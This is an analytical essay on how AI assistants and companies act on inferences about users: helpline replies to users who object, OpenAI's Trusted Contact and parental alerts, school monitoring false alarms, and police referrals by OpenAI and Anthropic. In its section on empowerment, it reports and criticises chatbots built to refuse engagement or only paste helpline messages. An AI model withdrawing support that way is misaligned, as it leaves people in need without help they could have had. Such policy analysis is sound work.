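Here *a* is the probability that the user is impaired. If wrongly trusting is 20 times as bad, a model with Qwen's rates would do more good than harm by reconsidering if fewer than about 14% of objectors were impaired. In the earlier example of a million users, 9% were. If wrongly trusting is 50 times as bad, the limit falls to 6%, and reconsidering would do more harm than good in that example.

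If the model gives way equally often whether it is right or wrong, *c* equals *k* and the limit becomes D / (D + T), which is the action threshold. Indiscriminate yielding therefore helps only when the assistant shouldn't have responded in the first place. An assistant may come close to yielding this way when it judges someone's state of mind. Qwen could find its mistake by working through a multiple-choice question again, but the assistant couldn't learn that the nurse's child was ill by rereading the conversation and would have to ask her.

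The assistant also has to give the nurse's answer proper weight. Ma and colleagues gave four small models the same information either as a reference note or as the user's own belief, introduced by "I think". All four corrected fewer mistakes on average when the information came from the user. Qwen3-8B corrected 54% with the reference note and 40% with the user's belief. Some discount is reasonable, since people are often wrong about general facts, but the nurse is the source of almost everything an assistant can learn about her week.

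Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to update on evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, such training reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B yielded to pressure by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced how often the model updated on evidence by about 50 points. Teaching both skills together helped, though not on every dataset. A company that wants its assistant to hold firm with suicidal users should therefore check that it still takes a user's explanation into account.

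### Empowerment and persuasion

In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (March 2026), Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues proposed a different approach to crises. They argue that some companies, to limit their legal liability, design chatbots to refuse to engage or to send a standard helpline message. This protects users from bad advice, but it withdraws support when they most need it. Some people have no one else to talk to, can't afford the available services or have had bad experiences with them. A teenager describing their distress for the first time may take a standard message as a rejection and not try again.

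One proposal would model chatbots on community helpers, the teachers, clergy and peers who learn to recognise a crisis and connect people to care. The chatbot would ask directly about risk, stay in the conversation, be open about its limits and work out a next step the user finds feasible. It might help the user rehearse a call to a crisis line. The proposal covers adults and older adolescents. Under it, governments would protect developers from some liability if they follow agreed guidelines.

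It presents an argument rather than trial results, and several of its authors have worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, or for a company that sells suicide-prevention training. The audit also suggests that withdrawal is no longer the usual problem, since 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to keep talking in more than four-fifths of their replies to users who refused outside help. But in *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found that making eight models engage more with suicidal users did not reliably make their replies less risky. Giving the models a protocol written by clinicians made their replies less risky and also made them refuse to engage less often.

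Training for lay helpers puts more weight on persuasion. The best-known course, QPR (question, persuade, refer), teaches people to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it. On this view, helpers should expect a first refusal and then try to find out the reason for it. Quinnett (2023), in *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program*, cites studies in which such training improved helpers' knowledge and skills, although these fade over time. The evidence that the training gets suicidal people into care is weaker, and Quinnett, who developed the course, concedes that the services people are referred to are often unavailable and sometimes harmful.

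People who have been suicidal are warier of persuasion than professionals are. During the work on *Development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, professionals and carers strongly backed telling helpers to seek professional help for a suicidal person. Panel members who had been suicidal did not, and some described punitive hospital care. In *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014) surveyed professionals and people with such experience, and accepted a recommendation only if at least 80% of each group endorsed it. Of 436 recommendations, 164 passed. A company could require the same agreement from both groups when deciding what its assistant does after a user objects.

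*Co-developing suicide prevention guidelines for Pakistan* tells helpers not to let a suicidal person convince them that the situation isn't serious. That makes sense for a friend who has asked directly and seen the warning signs, but it would be dangerous in an assistant. If an assistant followed this rule every time it flagged a user as at risk, and most of those flags were wrong, thousands of well people would have no way to correct it. Kaveladze and colleagues propose a milder rule, that chatbots should recommend emergency care when appropriate "even when users push back", but they don't explain how a chatbot should treat a user who says there is no emergency.

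Persuasion is appropriate for the users in the audit, who had said that they wanted to die. When an assistant has only inferred a crisis, it should find out whether there is one before trying to persuade the user to accept outside help. Asking what puts the user off calling, which the chatbots rarely did, would help with both. The user might say that she is frightened of the police getting involved, or that the assistant has misread her and she has nothing to call about.

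### A reply that takes the objection seriously

Suppose the nurse had written that she couldn't face another winter, that it would all be over by Friday and that she had given her plants away. The assistant offers a helpline number, and she replies that it has misread her. It could answer:

> You wrote that it will all be over by Friday and that you've given your plants away. I took that to mean you might be thinking about suicide, but I could be wrong. What happens on Friday, and why did you give the plants away? If this is about leaving the job, I'll stop asking about suicide and help with your letter. If you are thinking about suicide, you can tell me that too. The helpline number is there either way.

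The reply names the evidence, so she knows what to explain. The inference was fair, since the Pakistani guidelines list giving away valued possessions as a warning sign. The reply also uses the word "suicide", as the guidelines for lay helpers recommend.

The assistant asks open questions. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to check their understanding by asking, "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" That question is polite, but it invites a yes or no, and the assistant learns much less from a bare "no" than from the user's account of what happens on Friday.

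If the assistant says what would change its assessment, it shows a person who is hiding a crisis which story to tell, though she could probably guess it anyway. But it also gives the nurse a commitment she can hold the assistant to, and the assistant can't keep finding new reasons for concern in the same two sentences.

If she answers that Friday is her last shift and that the flat above the bakery gets no light, the assistant should accept this, admit its mistake and write the letter. But it shouldn't certify that she is well. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) points out that a user may hear "you are definitely fine" as a medical conclusion.

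If she says only that she is fine and wants to drop the subject, the assistant has learned little. It can still write the resignation letter, which is harmless in this respect, without repeating the number it gave earlier. It should be much more careful if she asks about lethal doses of the drugs on her ward. If she says she has been thinking about suicide, it should ask what would make it hard to talk to someone tonight. Her anger wouldn't prove that it was wrong to offer help. Another user interviewed by Tang and colleagues was furious when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had been right.

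The same reply would need changes if the assistant suspected psychosis. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* includes a criterion on whether a reply to someone with delusions keeps asking about the content of their beliefs, presumably because such questions can draw the person further into them. If a user objects that newscasters really are reading her thoughts, the assistant could avoid discussing the newscasters and instead ask how she has been sleeping and whether anyone close to her knows what is going on.

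## Alerts to relatives, parents and schools

A user can refuse a chatbot's recommendation to tell a friend, but nobody can take back a message the company has sent to that friend. OpenAI began alerting the parents of teenagers in September 2025, and in May 2026 it let adults choose somebody to receive similar alerts. American schools were already using software that alerts staff to worrying messages, and some have data on how often those alerts were mistaken.

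### How Trusted Contact works

In OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the company presents the adult feature as a way to connect people in crisis with someone they already trust. It is optional. Suppose the nurse had set it up and chosen the cousin who owns the bakery. She then writes the message from the earlier example, in which it will all be over by Friday and she has given her plants away. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the help page as it stood in August 2026, the process has these steps:

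| Step | What happens | What the nurse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | She names one adult and ticks a consent box | Choose whom she likes, or nobody |
| Acceptance | Her cousin has a week to accept | Ask someone else if the cousin declines |
| Detection | Automated monitoring flags possible talk of suicide | Nothing, because she doesn't know about it yet |
| Warning | ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her cousin | Contact her cousin first |
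| Review | Trained people assess the conversation, with a target of under an hour | Nothing that OpenAI describes |
| Notice | If the reviewers see a serious concern, the cousin gets a short message | Explain herself to her cousin |

The warning is the most useful step for someone who wants to contest the flag, because she learns about it before anyone she knows does. OpenAI also promises not to send the conversation to a reviewer or notify anyone without this warning. By contrast, users had to discover Claude's reminder and ChatGPT's model switching for themselves.

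She might answer the warning by mentioning her last shift and the dark flat above the bakery. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the reviewers would read that answer, or whether she could stop the notice by removing her cousin during the review. She can remove a contact at any time, but OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* states that the contact then receives a message about the removal. If that message arrived at five in the morning, it might well worry her cousin too.

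The notice is deliberately vague. The cousin would read that the nurse had "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern", along with a warning that the system may have misread her, but would not see a transcript. The warning is honest, but the cousin can't tell from it whether this notice is a mistake.

On the August help page, OpenAI describes no way to dispute the flag afterwards or have a correction sent to the contact. It invites feedback on the feature through a chat bubble. It also explains that the cousin can object to the company's use of their personal details by declining the role or giving it up. It doesn't explain how the nurse can object to the judgement about her, or tell her whether a mistaken flag would stay on her account.

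In practice the nurse would have to appeal to her cousin, who may be a better judge than the reviewers because the cousin knows when her last shift is and has seen the flat. OpenAI advises users to talk to the person before adding them as a contact and to agree on what kind of check-in would help. The nurse could use that conversation to mention that she writes gloomy messages after night shifts. If the cousin still has doubts, the nurse can show them the chat, although it may contain other things she would rather keep private.

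The cousin can also pass the concern on to others. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide, to consider reaching another trusted person if the user doesn't answer, and to call the emergency services if they believe the user is in immediate danger. A nurse sleeping after a night shift with her phone off could wake to find that her mother has heard about the concern and police officers are at the door. OpenAI would have sent only a short, careful message, but it can't control what a frightened relative does after reading it.

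### Consent given in advance

Naming a contact beforehand avoids part of the circularity problem. When the nurse chose her cousin, nobody was questioning her judgement. If she objects to an alert tonight, OpenAI can point to her earlier endorsement instead of imagining what she would want on reflection. Psychiatric advance directives, in which people record their wishes about treatment for a future episode of illness, rest on the same idea.

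In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside described focus groups with members of peer support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. Participants thought it would help to choose, while they were thinking clearly, someone to contact when the thoughts became overwhelming.

They asked for something slightly different from what OpenAI built. A person can want someone to turn to without wanting software to decide when to alert that person. The nurse has agreed to both, but she can't know how often the software will get it wrong. OpenAI's launch post and help pages don't include the number of notices sent or the share that contacts found to be mistaken. Its spokesperson told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures.

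She also doesn't know exactly what would trigger a notice. Before the launch, Futurism asked whether users would have to state an intention to kill themselves, or whether signs of mania or delusion would be enough. OpenAI has since limited the notices to suicide, so the nurse's original message about the bakery shouldn't lead to one. But it hasn't defined a "serious safety concern", and users can't set their own threshold. A user who often says she wishes she were dead might want her contact to be told only if she mentions a plan. OpenAI could let her choose that when she signs up, along with whether the reviewers should wait for her answer.

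Few people can consent in advance to Trusted Contact if they have never heard of it. The NPR reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a message about the feature. When a colleague opened a new account, ChatGPT didn't mention it during setup. The colleague asked the voice assistant about it, and it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature wasn't yet available by voice, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts and severe distress.

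Some users would be consenting to alerts during a crisis. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency. A late offer is still worth making, since a distressed user may have no better chance to accept and can withdraw afterwards. But if a company accepts a user's consent in that state, it can hardly claim she isn't thinking clearly when she says an hour later that it has misread her.

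The feature will probably miss many of the people who are most alone. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to sign up, partly because suicidal people often believe they are a burden. Futurism points out that some users confide in a chatbot because they don't want another person to know. OpenAI could reach them only by alerting someone they hadn't chosen, and many would presumably stop confiding in ChatGPT once they heard that it did this.

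### Alerts about teenagers

A teenager has much less control over who receives an alert. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either the parent or the teenager can propose linking their accounts, and the other has to accept. Linking turns safety notifications on by default. The teenager can undo the link at any time, but OpenAI then tells the parent. A thirteen-year-old has little choice about accepting the link if their parents make it a condition of using ChatGPT.

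OpenAI has widened the grounds for alerting parents. The first alerts concerned self-harm. In a July 2026 update to *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company added alerts for bans on teenagers' accounts for violent activity, and said these were not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. It added disordered eating in August. Trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and eating before OpenAI alerts a parent. For bans, OpenAI says only that the review "may differ".

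The parent learns the type of concern and whether OpenAI has closed the account, but doesn't get the conversation, even on request. OpenAI doesn't describe any warning to the teenager before the review, although adults receive one. A girl who has been writing a story about a suicidal character might first hear about the flag from her father. She can unlink the accounts, but that only prevents later alerts. Parents can contact OpenAI's support staff with questions about an alert, but the company doesn't describe a way for the teenager to dispute it. Her best evidence is therefore the chat, and showing it to her father means giving up the privacy that OpenAI was protecting.

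The alerts may also fail to arrive when they should. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers created more than a dozen new accounts for four invented teenagers and linked each account to a parent's. No parent received an alert, even though the testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations that lasted from a few minutes to an hour.

The testers received four alerts in a separate set of tests, on two accounts with weeks of messages about mental health. On the first account, the alerts came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. On the second, which they tested after OpenAI launched its new teen mode, both came within an hour. Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a single conversation is.

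OpenAI disputes this. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that linking two accounts can take several hours because the company first checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult. OpenAI has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked. The linking delay may explain why some accounts produced no alerts, but Common Sense Media found that others had been linked for more than three hours.

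The system sent no alerts for the new accounts, which is stronger evidence that it misses teenagers in danger than its sending only two alerts for 450 prompts. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource, but a crisis resource can be appropriate when telling a parent is not, and one alert about suicide could reasonably cover many messages on the subject. Common Sense Media's explanation is plausible, but four alerts are too few to establish it.

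If the explanation is right, an alert would be especially hard to contest. The emails the testers received didn't include the time of the conversation. A teenager would have to defend several weeks of messages without knowing which ones had led to the alert.

All four invented teenagers were in crisis, so the test can't measure how often OpenAI wrongly alerts a parent. But even a correct alert can do harm. Fourteen-year-old Amara, one of the four, lives with an abusive father. In her conversations she asks for a plan to end her life, and the testers' messages include a warning that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense Media includes her among the cases where a parent should have received an alert. Amara has an excellent reason to object to that alert, even though the inference that she is in crisis is correct. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian,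 and OpenAI doesn't describe anyone else the reviewers could contact instead. OpenAI could fix this by asking every teenager to name a second adult, such as an aunt or a teacher, when they link their account.

Other companies alert parents faster. In its reviews of mental-health apps made for teenagers, Common Sense Media found that an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A parent on the phone can at least ask what happened. The teenager has very little time to correct a misunderstanding before the call, but a disclosure as explicit as Amara's is hard to misunderstand.

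### What school monitoring shows about false alarms

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. Many students don't realise the software is there, and a student who needs the account for homework can't easily avoid it. Students also don't choose who receives the alerts.

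Vendors do not publish their false-alarm rates, but some districts keep records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, used records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. Gaggle flagged one student, Natasha Torkzaban, for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

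About a third of the alerts were therefore worth an official's attention. That is much higher than the positive predictive value of 12% in the example of a million users, but the two figures are hard to compare because an "issue" is a loose category. Gaggle also looks for violence and nudity, and an official could take an alert seriously without thinking the student was in danger. The officials may also have made mistakes, since they were judging children's intentions from much the same messages as Gaggle.

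In Polk County, Florida, officers told the school board that their safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, and that these had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases, about one for every seven alerts. The cases fell under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health examination of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

That figure can't show how often Gaggle was right, because it doesn't include what the examiners found. The alerts may have been very valuable if most of the 72 children were in serious danger, but if the examiners sent most of them home, the district put dozens of children through a frightening experience needlessly. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic rather than helpful.

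The one-in-seven ratio may also not hold elsewhere. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, so its safety programme received roughly one alert a year for every 800 of them. In Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of students were the subject of a Gaggle alert in a single year, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. The Polk County programme may have received only the most serious alerts, in which case one in seven would be far too high for Gaggle's alerts in general.

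Whoever receives an alert decides how to respond, and may respond much more harshly than the vendor intended. In 2023 a thirteen-year-old in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with friends, and Gaggle flagged it. Police arrested her that morning, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that he wished the school had treated the joke as a teachable moment. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, so the school had little freedom to do that.

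Contesting an alert can be difficult even when the evidence is a photograph. Lawrence officials called in students from a photography class because Gaggle had detected nudity in their work. The software had already deleted the pictures from the students' school accounts. Students who had backups on their own devices showed that it was a false alarm, and the district later adjusted the settings. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the administrators couldn't see the flagged images either. A student without a backup therefore had only her word to offer. Any system that flags a message or picture should keep a copy that both the student and the reviewer can examine.

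### Whether the alerts save lives

Educators credit the software with saving lives. Lawrence officials said it had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and school board member Anne Costello defended the monitoring as a trade-off "for the greater good".

Suppose, for illustration, that 36 of the 1,200 alerts in Lawrence, or 3%, concerned imminent threats. By the threshold formula, acting on every alert would be worthwhile if the response does more than about 32 times as much good when the threat is real as it does harm when it isn't. A quiet talk with a counsellor could easily meet that standard. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, even welcomes less serious alerts because they let her meet students she doesn't know. One student there, whom the school called in over a mildly violent scene in a short story, was glad that the staff were being safe but thought it "a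 bit much".

An involuntary examination is very unlikely to meet the same standard. The district's count of threats therefore supports talking to students, and perhaps calling their parents, but ordering an examination would require much more information.

Detecting a threat also doesn't always save a life, because some of these students would never have acted, and a friend or teacher might have noticed others. Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing suicide attempts in districts that had adopted the software with attempts in similar districts that adopted it later. Without such a comparison, it is believable but unproven that the alerts save lives, and the number could be small or large.

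OpenAI's case for Trusted Contact is more indirect. The company relies on research showing that social connection protects people against suicide, and Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, endorsed choosing someone in advance. This is a good reason to think a call from a friend helps, but it doesn't show that an automated notice will get the friend to call in time, or that the call will go well if the user feels that ChatGPT has exposed her. OpenAI could begin to find out by asking both the user and the contact afterwards whether the notice was accurate and whether it helped. This would also let a user like the nurse report that a notice was wrong, which she currently has no way to do.

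### The students' lawsuit in Lawrence

In August 2025 nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district. They argued that the monitoring violated their constitutional rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. Some were student journalists, whose notes and drafts the software could search.

The district asked the court to dismiss many of the claims. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* reported that the superintendent declared the district had stopped using Gaggle, whose $162,000 contract had ended that summer. But the district had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring, and it didn't tell the court, according to Smith in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. If changing suppliers were enough to end a case, a district could avoid ever defending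 the monitoring itself.

In spring 2026 the judge removed the school board and two administrators from the case but let the constitutional claims against the district continue, The Lawrence Times reported in *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. The students had also requested records about the change of software in October 2025. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*, the district acknowledged the requests but produced no records, and the judge ordered it to comply.

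That summer the judge also ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for the records dispute (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The main case was still running at the end of September. A student called in over a single essay is unlikely to find lawyers willing to do that much work just to learn how the software works.

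## Reports to police and crisis services

The most drastic response to an adverse inference is to report the user to the police. The inference is usually that she intends to hurt someone else, so other people may die if the company wrongly trusts her.

### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*, an automated system had flagged conversations about weapons, and OpenAI's employees had debated whether to alert the Canadian police but decided against it.

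O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Human reviewers had found that the account broke OpenAI's rules and banned it. They also considered referring it to the police, but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral at the time.

O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the same account today. She said the company had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and policing, and had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning an attack may never mention the target, means or timing to ChatGPT. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the looser criteria to the public in April, but O'Leary's letter of 26 February dated the work with the experts to several months earlier. OpenAI therefore seems to have begun loosening its criteria before the attack,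 without applying the looser ones to the account it had banned in June.

In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured the Canadian government that the company would review old cases, as the law professor Robert Diab reports in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* Any company that changes its reporting threshold should routinely do the same, even when it raises the threshold, because some people it has already reported may no longer meet the standard.

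The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI found a second account after the shooter's name became public, and passed it to the police.

Nobody knows whether an earlier report would have saved lives. Diab points out that the police already knew the shooter well. Officers had made several mental-health calls to the home, and the shooter had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Police had also taken guns from the household, and their lawful owner then petitioned to get them back. If OpenAI had told officers about the conversations, they might have taken the guns more seriously, or they might have done nothing more. The family of one victim is suing OpenAI for failing to report the account, according to MobileSyrup.

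OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk, but the evidence it accepts has changed, which affects anyone who wants to contest a referral. Suppose the nurse comes home from a terrible shift and writes that she could kill her ward manager. She might once have argued in her defence that she had described no method and set no date. That defence is much weaker under the flexible criteria, and a reviewer might also notice that she works with dangerous drugs.

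### From a flag to a referral

In its April post, OpenAI describes a four-stage process. Automated systems first scan what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. Trained staff then review the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review.

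When a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate it further and assess the overall risk using structured criteria, which OpenAI doesn't publish. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The post doesn't describe OpenAI calling the police about users who may harm only themselves.

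The user doesn't take part in any of these stages. Trusted Contact warns an adult before her conversation goes to a reviewer, but the police referral process doesn't. OpenAI has a good reason for this, because a warning could lead someone planning an attack to delete evidence, hide a weapon or act sooner.

This reason is strongest when an attack may be hours away, and the company shouldn't wait for an explanation then. It is weaker when several days pass between the message and the police visit. ChatGPT could also ask about an alarming message without revealing that anyone might report it. If the nurse writes that she could kill her manager, "What happened on the ward?" is a natural reply, and the reviewers could then read her answer as well as the threat.

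OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't give the countries or agencies involved, the number of arrests, or the number of referrals in any earlier quarter. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users a year earlier, so OpenAI reports perhaps one in four million users each quarter.

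Most referrals could be mistaken even if there are few of them. In the earlier invented example, a mistaken police visit did as much harm as a needed one did good, so at least 100 of every 200 referrals would have to be correct. But preventing a murder does far more good than that. Suppose a correct referral does ten times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. The action threshold then falls to about 9%, and OpenAI could defend a process in which only 18 of every 200 referrals were correct and police visited the other 182 people each quarter for no good reason. The public can't tell from a count of referrals whether the number of mistakes is closer to 2 or to 182.

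OpenAI says its referrals help to disrupt violent plots. As support, it cited two news reports, one about a stalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer who denies the accusations against him. Even if both referrals were correct, they would show very little about the other 200 or so, because OpenAI chose the examples itself.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI intends to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of bans. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger. OpenAI would have to ask the police for this, and some forces would refuse, but even a partial figure would help.

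### Two users who threatened Anthropic

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user in San Francisco claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic reported the user to the police the following Tuesday morning and banned his account. A spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard the safeguards had worked as intended. The man told the newspaper he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, recounts the case from the Standard's reporting.

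The man admits he wrote the words but denies that he meant them. His denial alone is weak evidence, but he had made a factual claim that someone could check independently. If he had never bought a rifle, it would be much easier to believe he was joking. The police could check this, but Anthropic couldn't. Anthropic could have checked whether he often wrote violent jokes to Claude, which might have made this one less alarming.

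Most companies would call the police about a message like this, and Anthropic had particular reason to be careful. Days later, in its lobby, security guards stopped a man who said that an executive would be killed. But Anthropic was judging whether a threat against itself was serious. A company in that position can hardly be neutral, so an appeal against its judgement should go to someone outside it.

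A similar case in South Korea had a clearer outcome. On 24 November 2026 a man in his forties, annoyed by Claude's answers, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives as freight. Anthropic passed his messages and details to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Eight days later, officers went to his flat in Namyangju, near Seoul, with a special operations unit on standby. He told them he had been angry and sworn at the AI as a joke. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (Kim, 2026) reports that the officers found no explosives, judged that he posed no danger and closed the matter on the spot.

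The Korean man got the kind of prompt ruling the nurse wants, from someone who looked at evidence from outside the chat, but only because the police had already come to his home. According to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026), the authorities were still considering whether the messages were a crime. A person can therefore persuade the police that he is harmless and still face a criminal investigation for what he wrote.

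The visit also came after eight days, which might have been too late if the man had been about to send a bomb. He wasn't, so there was plenty of time to ask him what he meant.

### A woman who used Claude as a diary

Investigators say a thirty-year-old woman in Florida told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them, and the company reported them. Deputies then arrested her at home.

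*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that court records list a charge under a Florida law against written or electronic threats to commit a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The charge is a second-degree felony (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The court appointed a public defender and set a hearing for 2 November. According to the sheriff, the woman said she uses AI like a diary.

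Her explanation could support two defences. The first is that she was venting and never intended to shoot anyone, which disputes the inference about her state of mind. The second is that she never intended to threaten anyone, because she didn't expect a person to read what she wrote. The Florida law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, so a court may have to decide whether a message to Claude counts. Anthropic's human reviewers, who reported her, could also be a reason to treat her messages as something others could see.

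The diary explanation is plausible. People write in diaries about things they would never do, and many use chatbots the same way. But some people who commit violence also write about it first, and the message about the gun makes what she wrote harder to dismiss. Anthropic had good reason to involve the police. The prosecution will still have to prove that she committed a crime.

She has much better means of defending herself than most people a company misjudges. A lawyer can demand the evidence, the judge is independent of Anthropic, and she doesn't have to prove her innocence. But she got these protections only after her arrest. The court will decide only whether she broke the law, not whether Anthropic's threshold for reporting is sensible, so Anthropic could go on reporting the same kind of message even if the court acquits her.

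### A farmer whose messages arrived without the replies

In the Brazilian case, investigators accuse a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The case reached the police after OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

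If the lawyer is right, the police had the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies, which can change what the messages mean. Suppose a user writes, "He kills the boy and waits for the police." This is alarming on its own, but much less so if ChatGPT has just asked how the last chapter of his novel ends. A court needs the replies whether they help the user or count against him, as they might if ChatGPT kept asking whether he was serious and he kept saying yes.

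A Florida case gives some support to the lawyer's complaint. OpenAI reported a man who had written about killing his former girlfriend. The Daily Wire, quoting the Palm Beach Post, reports that the logs a deputy reviewed also contained only the man's messages. The deputy thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than a passing outburst. The missing replies probably mattered less here, because the woman could tell the police how he had been harassing her. A court later sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

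OpenAI's reviewers read flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation, because automated systems can miss a user's intent. The police also need that context to judge intent, including the assistant's replies. Leaving out the replies does little to protect the user's privacy, since the police already have everything he wrote. He may have no copy of the conversation himself if OpenAI has closed his account.

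Summaries can also make a disputed accusation look settled. OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes the arrest as having prevented potential harm. A language model generated that summary. The arrest may well have saved a child's life, but nobody could say so with confidence until a court had heard the man's side.

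### What each person could contest

These users had different disputes, but none had a chance to explain before the company made its report:

| User | Main dispute | First chance to explain | Evidence from outside the user's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco man | He was joking | After the report and the ban | Whether he had bought a rifle |
| South Korean man | He was angry and joking | When police came to his home | No explosives in the flat |
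| Florida woman | She was writing a diary | After her arrest | Her earlier chats, and what she did with any gun |
| Brazilian farmer | He denies guilt, and the messages lack context | After his arrest | ChatGPT's replies |

The police or a court can correct the suspicion in each case, but they and the company can't correct each other's records. In its April post, OpenAI offers an appeal against "enforcement decisions", which include bans and other action on an account. It says it reviews these appeals "to confirm the outcome", though a review could also reverse it. A user who wins may get her account back, but OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the police that it has reversed its decision.

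Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about how it decides whether to report a user. Constantin quotes Anthropic's privacy policy, which lets the company share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. This is broader than OpenAI's standard, because it includes property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. But the policy only sets out what Anthropic may do, and Brinsa could find no public account of who decides, how quickly or by what threshold.

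Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno looked for the same information in *AI Accomplices?*, a paper they published in November 2026 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. According to Brinsa, they examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta disclose about their handling of violent content. In an earlier paper, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026), they argued that responsibility inside AI companies is spread among executives and system designers. That makes an appeal harder, because a user needs to find someone with the authority to say that the report was a mistake.

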